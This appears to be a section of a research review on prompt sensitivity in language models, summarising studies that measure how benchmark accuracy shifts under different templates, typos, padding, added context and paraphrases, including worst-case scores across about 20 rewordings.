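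Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Automatic scoring often compares the probabilities of fixed answer options or looks for an exact string, so it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. With this kind of scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

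Average accuracy can stay stable while answers to individual questions change, because some become right while others become wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, with one model tested per benchmark. The answers were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the share was 52%.

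Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example: a template that helps on one example hurts on another. So no single template is worst for every question, and comparing average accuracies misses much of the sensitivity to templates. Sadrieh also trained models on several phrasings together. Gradients from different phrasings often point in opposite directions, so Sadrieh changed how training combines them. This nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

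*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos, spacing and word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
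|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

All of these models except GPT-5 lost less than one point under paraphrase, so they would have looked almost invariant in a test that used only paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues caution that the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports larger losses with other paraphrases, of 6 to 10 points, for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which belong to two of the model families that Dasgupta and colleagues studied.

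Some pairs of changes also reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss under the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that simply counting disagreements between wordings mixes this randomness with sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimates of the variance due to wording as upper bounds.

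### The worst of several rewordings

All the figures in the last table come from applying the same kind of change to every question. An attacker can choose a different rewording for each question, and Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) come closer to this case in *The Wording Effect*. They generated about 20 rewordings per problem and counted a problem as correct in the worst case only if the model solved the original and every rewording. They tested eight open models on three benchmarks, using settings that remove random variation between runs.

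On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% when each problem was scored on its best wording, but only 38.2% when each was scored on its worst. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst cases was 74.7 points.

A model can have such a low worst-case score even if it solves almost every rewording. If it had an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 rewordings, it would solve all of them only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. Real failures aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much the score depends on the number of rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, counts failures on one paraphrase separately from failures on at least one of five.

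Thakur and colleagues' worst-case figures may be too pessimistic if some rewordings change the correct answer. The rewordings can remove content or add ambiguity, and the researchers used a language model to check that the correct answer stayed the same. They didn't compare its results with human judgments. When they used a different model both to check the rewordings and to grade the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, but the models' ranking by fragility hardly changed.

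For valid rewordings, however, the figures give too optimistic an estimate of the worst case, because Thakur and colleagues fixed the rewordings before testing the models and didn't search for the most damaging ones. If 20 words in a prompt each have two suitable synonyms, the prompt has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible wordings, so a test of 20 rewordings can easily miss a harmful one.
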